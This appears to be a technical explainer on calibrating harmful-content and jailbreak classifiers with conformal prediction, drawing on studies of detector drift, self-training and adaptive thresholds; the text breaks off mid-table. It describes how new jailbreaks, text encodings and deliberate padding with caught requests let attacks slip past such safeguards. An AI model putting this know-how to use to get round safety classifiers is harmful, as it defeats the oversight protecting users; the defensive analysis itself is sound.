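# Keeping a miss-rate target for harmful-content classifiers as jailbreak techniques change

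## What a miss-rate target promises and how a new jailbreak breaks it

A harmful-content classifier is a machine-learning model that screens requests to an AI system for those that seek dangerous help. It gives each request a harm score, and a higher score means the request is more likely to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags and blocks every request that scores at or above it and lets the rest through.

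The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful requests that a classifier does not flag. The false positive rate is the share of benign requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces the miss rate but raises the false positive rate. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), which studied warning systems for cars and robots, points out that the severity of this trade-off depends on how much the scores of safe and unsafe cases overlap. Some threshold makes both error rates zero if the scores do not overlap, but no threshold can tell the cases apart if they overlap completely. A common practice is to choose a threshold once and keep it. For example, *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detection, computed both error rates for each candidate threshold on held-out data, chose one threshold,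 and used it for every attack in its tests.

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a harmful request past an AI system's safeguards. A universal jailbreak, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses the term, gets detailed answers to a whole list of harmful questions. Developers look for jailbreaks by red teaming, which means inviting people to attack the system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a bug-bounty programme in which participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). An operator can use the labelled attacks from such campaigns to set a threshold, but they include only attacks that someone had already thought of.

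Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its operator will tolerate a miss rate of 1%, or an average of one missed harmful request a day. The operator has 999 labelled attacks that the classifier did not train on, called the calibration set, and uses the classifier's scores on them to set the threshold.

Harmful requests are so rare that even a low false positive rate makes the service block far more benign requests than harmful ones. At a rate of 1%, it would block about 10,000 benign requests a day along with 99 harmful ones. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives a similar example of an e-mail filter that sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human analysts at a rate of 1% and 750 at 1.5%. To limit these false positives, the operator wants the highest threshold that still meets the miss-rate target.

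### From 999 attacks to a threshold

Split conformal prediction, so called because it keeps the calibration data separate from the training data, supplies that threshold. For n harmful calibration requests and a tolerated miss rate a, the threshold is the k-th lowest harm score, where k = ⌊a(n + 1)⌋, or a(n + 1) rounded down. With n = 999 and a = 0.01, a(n + 1) is exactly 10, so the threshold is the tenth lowest score. Barring ties, nine of the 999 calibration requests score below it.

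The proof that this works uses only ranks. The score of the next harmful request and the 999 calibration scores make 1,000 numbers. If nothing distinguishes the new request from the old ones, its score is equally likely to hold any rank from lowest to highest. The system misses the request only if its score falls below the tenth lowest calibration score, which would place it among the ten lowest of the thousand. The chance of that is 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, the chance of a miss is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most a. Ties can only lower this chance, since the system flags a score that equals the threshold. A poor classifier meets the same target as a good one but produces more false positives.

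The precise form of "nothing distinguishes the new request" is exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are too, even though they are not independent, since each card dealt changes what remains.

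The "+ 1" in the formula matters a good deal in small samples. Suppose the target is 1% and an operator has 100 calibration attacks. Setting the threshold at the second lowest score misses exactly 1% of those attacks, but the next harmful request then has a 2/101 chance of getting through, almost double the target. The conformal rule gives k = ⌊1.01⌋ = 1 and uses the lowest score.

It also sets a minimum sample size. For k to be at least 1, n must be at least 1/a − 1, which is 99 for a 1% target. With 98 harmful examples, k is zero and the only safe threshold is one that blocks everything. Luo and colleagues give the same minimum but recommend around 1.5/a − 1 examples to leave some margin, or 149 for a 1% target. They also prove that any rule that uses only the ordering of the scores, and guarantees a miss rate of at most a whatever the distribution, has a false positive rate of at least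 1 − (1 + n)a. With 49 examples and a 1% target, such a rule blocks at least half of all benign requests.

The calibration set must contain only harmful requests. Standard conformal methods produce a prediction set, a list of the labels that remain plausible for a case, and guarantee a certain coverage, the share of cases in which the true label is on the list. A coverage guarantee over all traffic would be useless here, because a classifier that never flags anything misses every harmful request but is wrong on only 100 of 1,000,000 requests. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that calibrating within one label guarantees coverage for that label separately, and on harmful requests coverage is one minus the miss rate.

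*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) generalises the rule from hits and misses to any bounded loss that shrinks as the system becomes more cautious. For instance, an operator could count a missed request for weapons help as a loss of 1 and a milder miss as 0.2. For each candidate threshold, the operator adds up the losses on the calibration set, adds the worst possible loss for the next request, and divides by n + 1. The operator then chooses the least cautious threshold at which the result is no more than a. For plain misses the worst loss is 1, so the example allows nine calibration misses plus one assumed miss, or 10 in 1,000, and the threshold is again the tenth lowest score.

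When future cases resemble the calibration cases, experiments support the theory. *ConformalGuard* tested several methods with a target false positive rate of 1%, using test data from the same distribution as the calibration data. The non-conformal methods were off by about 1.2 percentage points on average, which is more than the target itself, while conformal calibration kept the rate at or below 1%. The test measured false positives, but the same rank argument applies to misses if the labels are swapped.

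### What the average leaves out

The 1% is an average over the random draws of both the calibration set and the next request. An operator has only one calibration set, and its true miss rate may be higher than 1%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that, for independent draws without ties, the true miss rate varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions. With 999 attacks and a 1% target, its mean is 1% and its standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. Most calibration sets give a true miss rate between 0.5% and 1.7%, and a little under half give one above 1%. With the minimum of 99 attacks, the true miss rate varies much more, and about one set in seven gives a rate above 2%.

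An operator who wants the target to hold for their particular calibration set can require a stronger guarantee, such as a 95% probability that the true miss rate stays below 1%. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) points to the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, which provides this guarantee by setting the threshold at a lower score. In the running example, the threshold moves from the tenth lowest score to the fifth lowest, which reduces the average miss rate to 0.5% but blocks more benign requests. The minimum calibration sample also rises from 99 to 299.

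Neither version guarantees a miss rate for each jailbreak technique. The overall miss rate is an average of the rates for the separate techniques, weighted by each technique's share of harmful requests. A technique behind 1% of harmful requests could succeed every time, and the operator would still meet the target if the classifier caught everything else. The standard remedy is to calibrate separately for each technique. That requires at least 99 examples of every technique and some way to tell which technique a request uses. If a technique has no examples, this method blocks every request that uses it, which is logically sound but not useful.

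Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues say that their guarantee bounds the chance of failure for each case separately and leaves open whether failures occur together. They argue that this should matter very little to an individual driver, who rarely faces more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. A classifier's operator is in a similar position to the fleet company, because someone who finds one request that gets through can send close variants of it and share it with others.

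### When a new technique arrives

Now suppose a new jailbreak accounts for 5 of the 100 harmful requests a day, and the classifier misses 60% of those 5. The other 95 use the familiar techniques, and the threshold stays the same.

| | Harmful requests a day | Miss rate | Expected misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: familiar techniques | 100 | 1% | 1.00 |
| After: familiar techniques | 95 | 1% | 0.95 |
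| After: new technique | 5 | 60% | 3.00 |
| After: all harmful requests | 100 | 3.95% | 3.95 |

A jailbreak technique used in one of every twenty harmful requests has roughly quadrupled the number of misses, but the operator would have trouble noticing. The service now blocks about 96 harmful requests a day instead of 99. At a false positive rate of 1%, these are mixed in with some 10,000 blocked benign requests, a number that varies by about 100 from day to day by chance alone.

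The proof fails at the step that assumes the new request's score is equally likely to take each rank. The threshold is still the tenth lowest of 999 scores, and any harmful request that scores below it still ranks among the ten lowest of the thousand. But a request made with the new technique has a 60% chance of landing in the bottom ten, and a harmful request picked at random has a 3.95% chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues take this step in a single line of their proof, which uses exchangeability to treat the loss on the new request as a random pick from all n + 1 losses. Everything before that line is algebra that holds for any set of numbers. More calibration data of the old kind would not fix the failed step. With 99,999 familiar attacks, the operator would know the old 1% point very accurately, but requests made with the new technique would still often score below it.

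According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), no method of this kind can guarantee coverage under an arbitrary new distribution, but the loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If 5% of harmful requests are of a new kind, the distance is at most 0.05, so the miss rate can reach at most 6%. This bound is only slightly reassuring. Estimating the distance is impractical without knowing both distributions, as the same paper acknowledges, and attackers control the distance in this setting. If half of them adopt the new technique, the miss rate rises to 30.5%, and if all of them do, it rises to 60%.

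*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives older calibration examples less weight and shows that the loss of coverage stays small if the distribution drifts slowly, or if it changes abruptly but plenty of data have come in since. A new jailbreak meets neither condition on its first day, because the change is abrupt and the operator has no labelled examples from after it.

The example's 60% is invented, and a threshold set on one collection of prompts sometimes carries over to others well enough. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) set a threshold on 500 safe prompts, aiming for a 1% false positive rate, and got 1.2%. On paraphrased prompts, that threshold caught nearly as many harmful ones as the best possible threshold would have. But when the researchers put both harmful and benign prompts through a text encoding, every family of detectors lost its ability to separate the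 two. That is a worse problem than a misplaced threshold, because moving the threshold then catches more attacks only by blocking more prompts of every kind.

A calibration can also fail without an attacker. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set a jailbreak detector's threshold on 200 curated benign prompts, allowing 5% false positives. The false-positive rate stayed near 5% on other prompts from the same collection but overshot on prompts from real users. Removing the prompts with obvious jailbreak markers changed little. Calibrating on an equal number of real-user prompts lowered the rate, so the overshoot came from the source of the calibration prompts, not their number. That result is about benign traffic, but it should worry anyone whose 999 calibration attacks come from a red team. It is doubtful that attacks written by hired testers are exchangeable with those real attackers send, even at launch,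 before any new technique appears. How quickly a real detector then gets worse has to be measured.

### Three questions for any remedy

Remedies for this failure differ in which labels they need, which attacker they allow, and over what period their promise holds.

Labels are scarce, and the useful ones identify confirmed harmful requests, which a trusted reviewer has labelled harmful whether or not the classifier flagged them. The operator can easily send blocked requests to a reviewer, but a missed harmful request looks like any of the roughly 990,000 requests that went through that day. Unless somebody reports it or the operator samples unflagged traffic, it may be labelled weeks late or never.

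An oblivious attacker fixes all requests in advance, so the system's behaviour does not influence them. An adaptive attacker chooses each request after seeing how the system responded to the last one. A guarantee proved for oblivious attackers may not hold against adaptive ones.

The period over which the miss rate is averaged matters because a long average can hide a brief spike. A 1% target over a year allows 365 misses among 36,500 harmful requests. If every attacker switched to the new technique, the service would reach 365 misses in about six days, but it would still meet the annual target if it missed nothing for the rest of the year.

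The fixed threshold's main advantage is that it needs its 999 labels only once. Its miss-rate guarantee holds only while attackers' requests follow the same distribution as the calibration set, and even an oblivious attacker with a new technique breaks that assumption. The change cannot be detected from the threshold itself. Online methods, which move the threshold after each observed miss or catch, tolerate far more change in the attacks but need a steady supply of labels.

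## A jailbreak detector tested on ten months of attacks

Measuring how fast a detector goes out of date requires dated attacks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a jailbreak detector on the first month and tested it on the other nine. They then tried two ways of keeping up with new attacks without human labels. One retrains the detector on its own predictions, and the other checks whether a suspicious prompt draws harmful answers from a language model.

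### How the attacks got their dates

Most of the attacks are simulated. JailbreakChat was a website where people posted jailbreak templates, each with a blank for the harmful request, and voted on whether they worked. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived snapshots of the site, which showed how the votes for 76 templates changed over the year. For each day, they drew ten attacks at random, for a total of 3,000. About half the time, they imitated novices, who use whatever is popular, by choosing templates in proportion to their net votes. For the rest, they imitated experienced users by choosing templates in proportion to how fast the templates were gaining votes. A template entered the pool on the day it received the most net votes.

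The other 900 or so are real prompts from JailbreakHub, a research collection gathered from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. Its labels were unreliable, so the researchers used keyword filtering and extensive manual checking, and kept about a third of the 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks. Many of the rejected prompts were role-play stories that could not be used to make an arbitrary harmful request. The researchers filled the blanks in the templates with harmful requests, using each request only once so that a detector could not succeed by memorising them.

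The benign prompts came from WildChat, a log of real chatbot conversations. To find jailbreaks among them, the researchers ran the prompts through a language model, and a moderation tool flagged the answers to 1,200 of them. The researchers read those 1,200 prompts and found 54 jailbreaks. A jailbreak that failed against that model would still count as benign in the dataset.

Piet and colleagues studied only attacks that people wrote by hand, that fit in a single message and that work with many different harmful requests. They also assumed oblivious attackers, who either do not know about the detector or do not design prompts to evade it. Restricting the study this way is reasonable for measuring common attacks, since a reusable template is easy to share, but it leaves out attacks spread over several messages, attacks optimised by software, and attackers who test the detector first.

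The simulation probably makes detection easier by reusing templates. The draws included 74 of the 76 templates, each appearing about 40 times on average with a different request in the blank, so a detector that learns a template once will recognise dozens of later test cases. The simulation probably also makes detection harder, because each template is absent until its peak day and then arrives more abruptly than it would have in real traffic.

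### How fast the fixed detector got worse

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Over the whole period it missed about 4% of jailbreaks. Prompt Guard, a ready-made detector from Meta, missed 13.1% even at a false positive rate of 1%.

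These results are for a fixed false positive rate, whereas the operator in the running example fixes the miss rate at 1%. Based on figures from the last month, nine months after the first, the operator would block about 1,000 benign requests a day at a false positive rate of 0.1% and miss 5.5 of the 100 harmful ones. Lowering the threshold until the service blocked 10,000 benign requests a day would still leave 2.5 misses, above the target of one.

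The exact size of the decline is less certain than its direction. The researchers trained the fixed detector ten times with different random seeds, and its miss rate over the nine months averaged 4.2%, give or take 2 percentage points. The 5.5% for the last month comes from a single run.

### Retraining the detector on its own labels

Self-training, also called pseudo-labelling, treats a classifier's predictions as if they were correct labels. Piet and colleagues applied it as follows:

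1. People label every prompt from the first month, and the researchers train a detector on those labels.
2. The detector labels every prompt that arrives in the following week as a jailbreak or benign.
3. The researchers add the week's prompts to the training set with those labels, right or wrong.
4. They train a new detector on everything collected so far and use it for the next week.

Self-training reduced the detector's miss rate from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A detector retrained each week on correct labels for every prompt also missed 0.3%, but this would be far too expensive in practice. In the last month, the self-trained detector missed 0.3% of attacks and the fixed detector missed 5.5%, and retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly. A month of this dataset contains only a few hundred attacks, so 0.3% is about one missed attack.

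The method needed a good start, however. When people labelled only the first week, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1% at all. The researchers tested longer retraining intervals from this weaker start, with these miss rates at a false positive rate of 0.3%:

| Labels used for retraining | Every week | Every month | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed detector) | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
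| Correct labels | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| The detector's own labels | 2.7% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

The retraining interval hardly mattered when the labels were correct. When the detector trained on its own labels, retraining every two months did no better than leaving it unchanged. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-training raised the miss rate from 2.0% for the fixed detector to 2.5% with weekly retraining and 3.7% with retraining every two months. With a longer interval, an older detector labels more of the new attacks, and its mistakes go into the training set.

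Attempts to reduce computation also gave poor results, even with a full month of initial labels. All of these results are at a false positive rate of 1%. A smaller model, TinyLlama, had a miss rate of 6.5% without retraining, 5.4% with self-labels and 0.3% with correct labels. When only a final classification layer was trained, self-labels raised the miss rate from 3.6% to 4.4%, while correct labels lowered it to 0.1%. Retraining the original model on only the half of each week's prompts that it was least sure about gave a miss rate of 2.2%, slightly above the fixed detector's. Self-labels did match correct labels in the study's most favourable set-up, which used the full model, a month of human labels and all the later data.

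### Why self-labels worked here

Self-training can correct a detector only if the detector already labels most new attacks correctly. Even without retraining, this detector caught about 95% of the final month's jailbreaks, so correct labels for new attacks greatly outnumbered wrong ones.

Another experiment on human-written prompts suggests why. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) removed one type of jailbreak at a time from a detector's training data, then tested the detector on that type. It missed no attacks from two types that closely resembled others in the training data. Its highest miss rate was 8%, for the type least like the others. The comparison is somewhat rough because the researchers used a classifier to sort most of the jailbreaks into types, but it fits the pattern in the 2023 data, since many of that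 year's jailbreaks were variations on a few ideas.

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) makes the condition more precise for linear classifiers that keep a margin, meaning a minimum distance, between most examples and the decision boundary. Let m be the margin and d the furthest any example moves from one period to the next. If d is smaller than m, the classifier's loss after one round of self-training is at most 2/(1 − d/m) times its loss before, plus terms for limited data and for examples that no such classifier could separate. The loss is a measure of error that also penalises correct answers too close to the boundary. If d is half of m, the factor is 4.

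These errors can compound. Kumar and colleagues construct cases in which the loss doubles every two rounds until it reaches one half. Starting from 0.2%, that would take 18 rounds, or about four months of weekly retraining. The jailbreak detector's loss did not grow like this in nine months, so its data were far from the worst case. But the result means that a good record over nine months does not guarantee good performance in the tenth.

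The theory behind self-training assumes that a gradual shift moves each example a short distance. A new jailbreak that grows from 1% of attacks to 50% over several months doesn't fit this assumption, because each request uses either the old wording or the new one. Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of shift with images by slowly mixing in examples from the final period, and self-training did not help. Slow adoption of a new technique therefore gives an operator time to respond, but it doesn't make the technique easier for the old detector to label.

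### When a missed attack becomes a benign example

In the running example, the new jailbreak accounts for 35 harmful requests a week, and the classifier misses 60% of them. Self-training therefore labels 14 harmful and 21 benign. Suppose the next classifier can recognise the technique but cannot tell the 14 from the 21. It will fit its training labels best by treating every such request as benign, and the technique's miss rate will climb from 60% towards 100%. If the first classifier had missed only 40%, the same process would have pushed the miss rate towards zero. Real classifiers are messier, but the example shows how self-training can reinforce whichever label the old classifier gave more often.

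Malware researchers have run into the same problem, which *ADAPT* (2025) calls self-poisoning. *ADAPT* is a self-training method for malware detectors that tries to limit the problem by treating malicious and benign samples differently, because malware changes more often than benign software.

Keeping only the labels a classifier is confident about removes missed attacks that score just below the threshold, but not those it confidently labels safe. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found such confident misses in three released detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text given to a model. Biswas set each detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate on one dataset, then kept it while testing other kinds of attack. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the attack. On the attacks they missed, the detectors gave an average probability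 of at least 99% that the text was safe, so a confidence filter would keep most of these wrong labels. The usual measure of whether a classifier's confidence is justified would not reveal the problem, because it averages over mostly benign traffic. For one detector, this average error was 0.06 overall but 0.91 on attacks alone. Biswas's preprint concerns prompt injection, so the numbers may differ for jailbreaks.

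Self-training is also harder when attacks are rare. Jailbreaks make up about one in six prompts in the 2023 dataset, so a false positive rate of 0.1% adds only about 20 benign prompts to several thousand correctly labelled jailbreaks. In the running example, the same rate adds about 1,000 benign requests a day to fewer than 100 harmful ones, so more than nine in ten of the requests that self-training labelled harmful would be benign. Reviewers could remove the benign requests by checking everything the classifier flags, but they would not find the attacks it missed.

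Self-labels also can't show whether the operator is meeting the target. A request gets the label "harmful" only if the classifier flags it, so the miss rate measured against these labels is always zero. Piet and colleagues could report the true rates because they had checked the labels separately. An operator who retrains the classifier still needs confirmed harmful requests to set a new threshold, because the old one was chosen for the old classifier's scores.

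### Testing what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues expected self-training to fail on radically new attacks, so they built a second system, active monitoring. It ignores how a prompt resembles earlier attacks and tests whether the prompt works as a jailbreak:

1. A language model answers the prompt, and a moderation tool checks the answer. Only prompts with harmful answers go further.
2. Another language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it.
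3. The system combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each from a different category of harm, and collects the answers.
4. If the answers contain at least five categories of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

Changing the requests separates reusable jailbreaks from prompts that produced only one bad answer. The method needs no training on labelled attacks, but it relies on the moderation tool to detect harm.

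At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer and 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The self-trained detector missed 0.2% at the same false positive rate. Some of the misses in the 18.5% figure are deliberate, since an attempt that fails against the model does little damage. But the filter also drops a working jailbreak if its request was too mild to produce a harmful answer. The test in step 4 also misses attacks written for one specific request, which a determined attacker may use.

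Active monitoring did much better on attacks unlike those in the dataset. The researchers used two programs, AutoDAN and GCG, to generate 2,800 attack prompts, about three quarters of which drew harmful answers. These are the detection rates for the successful ones:

| Attack generator | Self-trained detector | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

The self-trained detector missed 0.2% of familiar kinds of attack but around nine in ten of these. If such prompts had appeared in its weekly traffic, it would have labelled most of them benign and then learned from those labels, though Piet and colleagues did not test this. Active monitoring also missed many of the machine-made attacks, because the step that separates the jailbreak from the request worked poorly on nonsensical text.

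The self-trained detector missed fewer than ten prompts in the original dataset. Of those misses, 57% drew harmful answers, and active monitoring caught 75% of the harmful cases. These percentages are consistent with four harmful answers from seven misses, with three of the four caught. Using both systems together raised the detection rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%.

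The researchers suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could add confirmed ones to the training data. False positives are a problem for that plan, because in the running example a 1% rate would send the analysts about 10,000 benign requests a day. Some of the study's false positives were harmful requests without a jailbreak, which this operator would want to catch, but others were ordinary prompts containing words such as "wound" or "abuse".

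### Detectors on later attacks

The attacks in this dataset date from 2023, when people still wrote most jailbreaks by hand and shared them on public forums. Later tests suggest that new attacks can cause far larger drops in performance than the slow decline seen that year.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, on 100 plainly worded harmful prompts and on 300 jailbreak prompts of three types that were not in its training data. The classifier missed 28% of the plain prompts and 50%, 80% and 88% of the three jailbreak types. The researchers chose these attacks, so the figures do not show how often such techniques appear in real traffic.

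In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how much a change of data source matters. He combined 18 datasets of attacks and benign prompts and trained classifiers on a language model's internal activity. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, a classifier scored a random malicious prompt higher than a random benign one 99.6% of the time. This fell to 91.2% when he held out one whole dataset at a time, because the classifiers had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. The result is another reason to doubt findings based only on red-team data, although the experiment did not follow attacks over time.

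The most recent evidence comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of a commercial safety classifier that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. From the threats that got past it between April and June, the researchers selected three jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content that its training had not covered. On requests about gambling, the original classifier missed 57% of the harmful ones and blocked 18% of the benign ones. On role-play prompts, it missed under 3% of the harmful ones but blocked 67% of the benign ones, so a new technique can also make a classifier block too many benign prompts.

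Because Ming and colleagues picked threats that had already evaded the classifier, their results show how badly it can fail within three months but not how fast its overall miss rate rose. Several of these researchers work for the company that sells the classifier. None of these later studies tracks a fixed detector's miss rate month by month on representative traffic, as the 2023 benchmark was at least designed to do.

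They do make that benchmark's favourable conditions look less dependable. Self-labels worked there when the detector already caught about 95% of new attacks. A classifier that misses 57% or 88% of a new threat would label most examples of that threat as benign. Sangfor's own system retrains only after people have confirmed a new threat and supplied at least 30 examples of it, which takes them about two hours each time.

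## Moving the threshold after each miss: adaptive conformal inference

An operator can also keep the classifier fixed and move only its threshold. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposes a simple rule for doing this each time a new label arrives. The rule is for prediction sets in general, but it applies directly to a miss-rate target.

The rule adjusts the level, which is the tolerated miss fraction from which the operator computes the current threshold. At launch the level equals the target, 0.01, so the threshold is the tenth lowest of the 999 calibration scores, as before. After each confirmed harmful request, the operator updates the level:

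new level = old level + step size × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the classifier missed the request and 0 if it caught it. The operator fixes a positive step size in advance, and Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. With that step size and a 1% target, each miss lowers the level by 0.00495 and each catch raises it by 0.00005, so 99 catches offset one miss.

The operator then computes a new threshold from the new level. The threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is the level times 1,000, rounded down, as in the conformal rule. One miss at launch changes the level to 0.00505, so the threshold becomes the fifth lowest score.

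When attacks change, a level of 0.01 no longer produces a 1% miss rate, but some other level may. The rule searches for that level by trial and error and needs no information about what changed.

Gibbs and Candès tested adaptive conformal inference on the volatility of 12 stocks and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, with a target error rate of 10%. Neither test included an adversary trying to defeat the method. A fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive level's error rate varied about as much as it would if each error were an independent event with a 10% chance. They sorted the election data by time zone, and the fixed level made many more errors whenever the results moved to a new zone, while the adaptive level again stayed near 10%.

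### Why benign requests must not count

Like the calibration set, the rule has to use only confirmed harmful requests. If the operator applied it to all traffic and counted every benign request as "no miss", each one would raise the level by 0.00005, and there are about 10,000 benign requests for every harmful one. The level would climb from 0.01 to 1 in about 19,800 requests, or roughly half an hour. At a level of 1, k is 1,000, more than the number of calibration scores, so the service would flag nothing. It would miss all 100 harmful requests a day, and the benign requests after each miss would quickly cancel its effect on the level.

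The classifier therefore compares every request with the current threshold, but the level changes only when a reviewer confirms that a request is harmful. In the formulas below, T is the number of confirmed harmful requests so far, and the example service receives 100 such requests a day.

*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) examines whether guarantees for methods of this kind hold when only selected steps count. The long-run miss-rate guarantee holds here because the operator updates the level and counts the misses on the same set of requests.

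### The bound and its proof

Write out the update for each of the first T harmful requests and add them all up. Every intermediate level appears once as a new level and once as an old level, so they cancel, which leaves

final level − starting level = step size × (target × T − misses)

or, rearranged,

misses = target × T + (starting level − final level) / step size

This identity is pure arithmetic and holds for any sequence of requests. It becomes a useful bound because the level can't wander far. If the level is below zero, the service flags everything, so it catches the next harmful request and the level rises. The level can therefore get below zero only through a single miss that starts from zero or above, and a single miss lowers it by less than one step size. The same reasoning applies at the top, since a service with a level above 1 flags nothing and the next harmful request must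 be a miss. Gibbs and Candès conclude that the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, where γ is the step size. Substituting this into the identity gives their published bound, in which L is the starting level:

|misses/T − target| ≤ (max(L, 1 − L) + γ) / (γT)

In the running example, the right-hand side is (0.99 + 0.005)/(0.005T), or 199/T. After a year and 36,500 harmful requests, the miss rate must be within about 0.55 percentage points of 1%.

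That bound is two-sided, and it is as large as 199 only because it allows for too few misses. In that case, the level climbs from 0.01 to just above 1 as the classifier keeps catching more than the target requires. An operator worried about harm cares about too many misses. These push the level down, and it starts only 0.01 above zero. Since the level stays above −0.005, the identity limits the excess to less than (0.01 + 0.005)/0.005, so misses exceed 1% of T by fewer than three.

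With 999 calibration scores, the limit is slightly tighter. The service already flags everything once the level is below 0.001, so the level can't fall below 0.001 − 0.00495 = −0.00395, and the excess can't be more than 2.79. In a year, the service would miss at most 367 harmful requests, compared with about 1,440 with a fixed threshold and the new jailbreak from the earlier example.

The same argument is more intuitive if we divide the level by the step size, which turns it into an allowance of misses. The allowance starts at two, grows by 0.01 with every harmful request, and falls by one with every miss. The service blocks everything while the allowance is below 0.2.

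The proof doesn't use probability, and *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) describes the setting as one with no stochastic assumption about the scores. The bound therefore holds even against adaptive attackers who know the classifier, the threshold and the step size, since the classifier still either catches or misses each request and the identity covers both outcomes. The lower limit on the level also holds, because no request can get past a service that blocks everything.

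The bound also holds when the classifier changes. Gibbs and Candès let the scoring model and the calibration scores differ at every step, so an operator could retrain the classifier each week and keep the same long-run guarantee, even if the retrained model's threshold was badly wrong at first. The rule would correct the threshold after some misses or some unnecessary blocking.

### When the service blocks everything

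The guarantee depends on blocking everything whenever the allowance runs out. With a 1% target and a step size of 0.005, two misses in a row are enough:

| Event | Level | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.01 | Tenth lowest calibration score |
| First miss | 0.00505 | Fifth lowest |
| Second miss in a row | 0.0001 | None: the service flags every request |
| 17 catches later | 0.00095 | None: the service flags every request |
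| 18 catches later | 0.001 | Lowest |
| 198 catches later | 0.01 | Tenth lowest |

At 100 harmful requests a day, 18 catches take a little over four hours, during which the service blocks about 180,000 requests, nearly all of them benign. Starting from launch, any two misses with fewer than 18 catches between them have the same effect as two in a row.

Reopening the service is harder than the table shows. The level rises only when reviewers confirm a harmful request, so they would have to find 18 harmful requests among the 180,000 blocked ones. If attackers stop sending harmful requests once the service closes, the level doesn't change. Two successful attacks could then shut out every user until the operator intervened.

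This would happen now and then even if attacks never changed. Suppose the calibration scores are perfectly representative, so that using the k-th lowest score misses exactly k in 1,000 harmful requests. Chance alone would still push the level below 0.001 a little under 2% of the time. That averages about 26 minutes a day, during which the classifier would block some 18,000 requests, compared with the usual 10,000 or so in a whole day.

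A new technique can make the problem much worse. In the example, the new jailbreak's misses amount to 3% of all harmful requests. If the missed requests score below all 999 calibration attacks, lowering the threshold to the lowest calibration score won't catch any of them. The overall miss rate is then at least 3% unless the service blocks everything, which it would have to do at least two-thirds of the time to bring the average down to 1%. If the missed requests instead score between the lowest and tenth lowest calibration scores, a modest change in the threshold catches them and the rule works as intended.

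In the worst case, attackers have a technique that always gets through unless the service blocks everything. After the first few misses, the level settles into a cycle in which the service lets one harmful request through, then blocks everything until it has caught 99 more. The miss rate is 1%, as guaranteed, but the service blocks every request 99% of the time.

A rule that ignores the data can produce the same cycle. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a deliberately useless baseline, the Trivial Predictor, which alternates in fixed proportions between prediction sets that contain everything and sets that contain nothing. It matches the target coverage exactly at the end of each cycle. A long-run guarantee on the miss rate therefore doesn't show that a classifier is any good, and an operator also needs to check how many benign requests the service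 blocked to meet it.

### False positives, single techniques and single days

The update never uses benign requests, so it places no limit on the false positive rate. By contrast, as *Beyond AUROC* notes, operators typically choose a threshold from benign data to keep false positives within a set limit. Adding such a limit to the adaptive rule would break its guarantee, because the rule would sometimes require a lower threshold than the limit allowed.

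Like the fixed threshold's guarantee, the bound covers only the average miss rate over all harmful requests, and attackers can exploit this. With a 1% target, each crude request that the classifier catches allows another hundredth of a miss, so 100 crude requests make room for one successful attack. By sending more crude requests, attackers can therefore succeed more often while the miss rate stays at 1%.

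The bound also doesn't guarantee the target miss rate on any particular day. A day with 100 catches and no misses adds one miss to the allowance. After 30 such days the allowance is 32, and attackers could cause all 32 misses in one burst.

### Choosing the step size

A larger step size makes the level respond faster to a change in attacks but also makes it jump around more. These figures are for the running example, with a starting level of 0.01:

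| Step size | Most misses above 1% of T | Misses in a row at launch before the service blocks everything | Catches needed to reopen |
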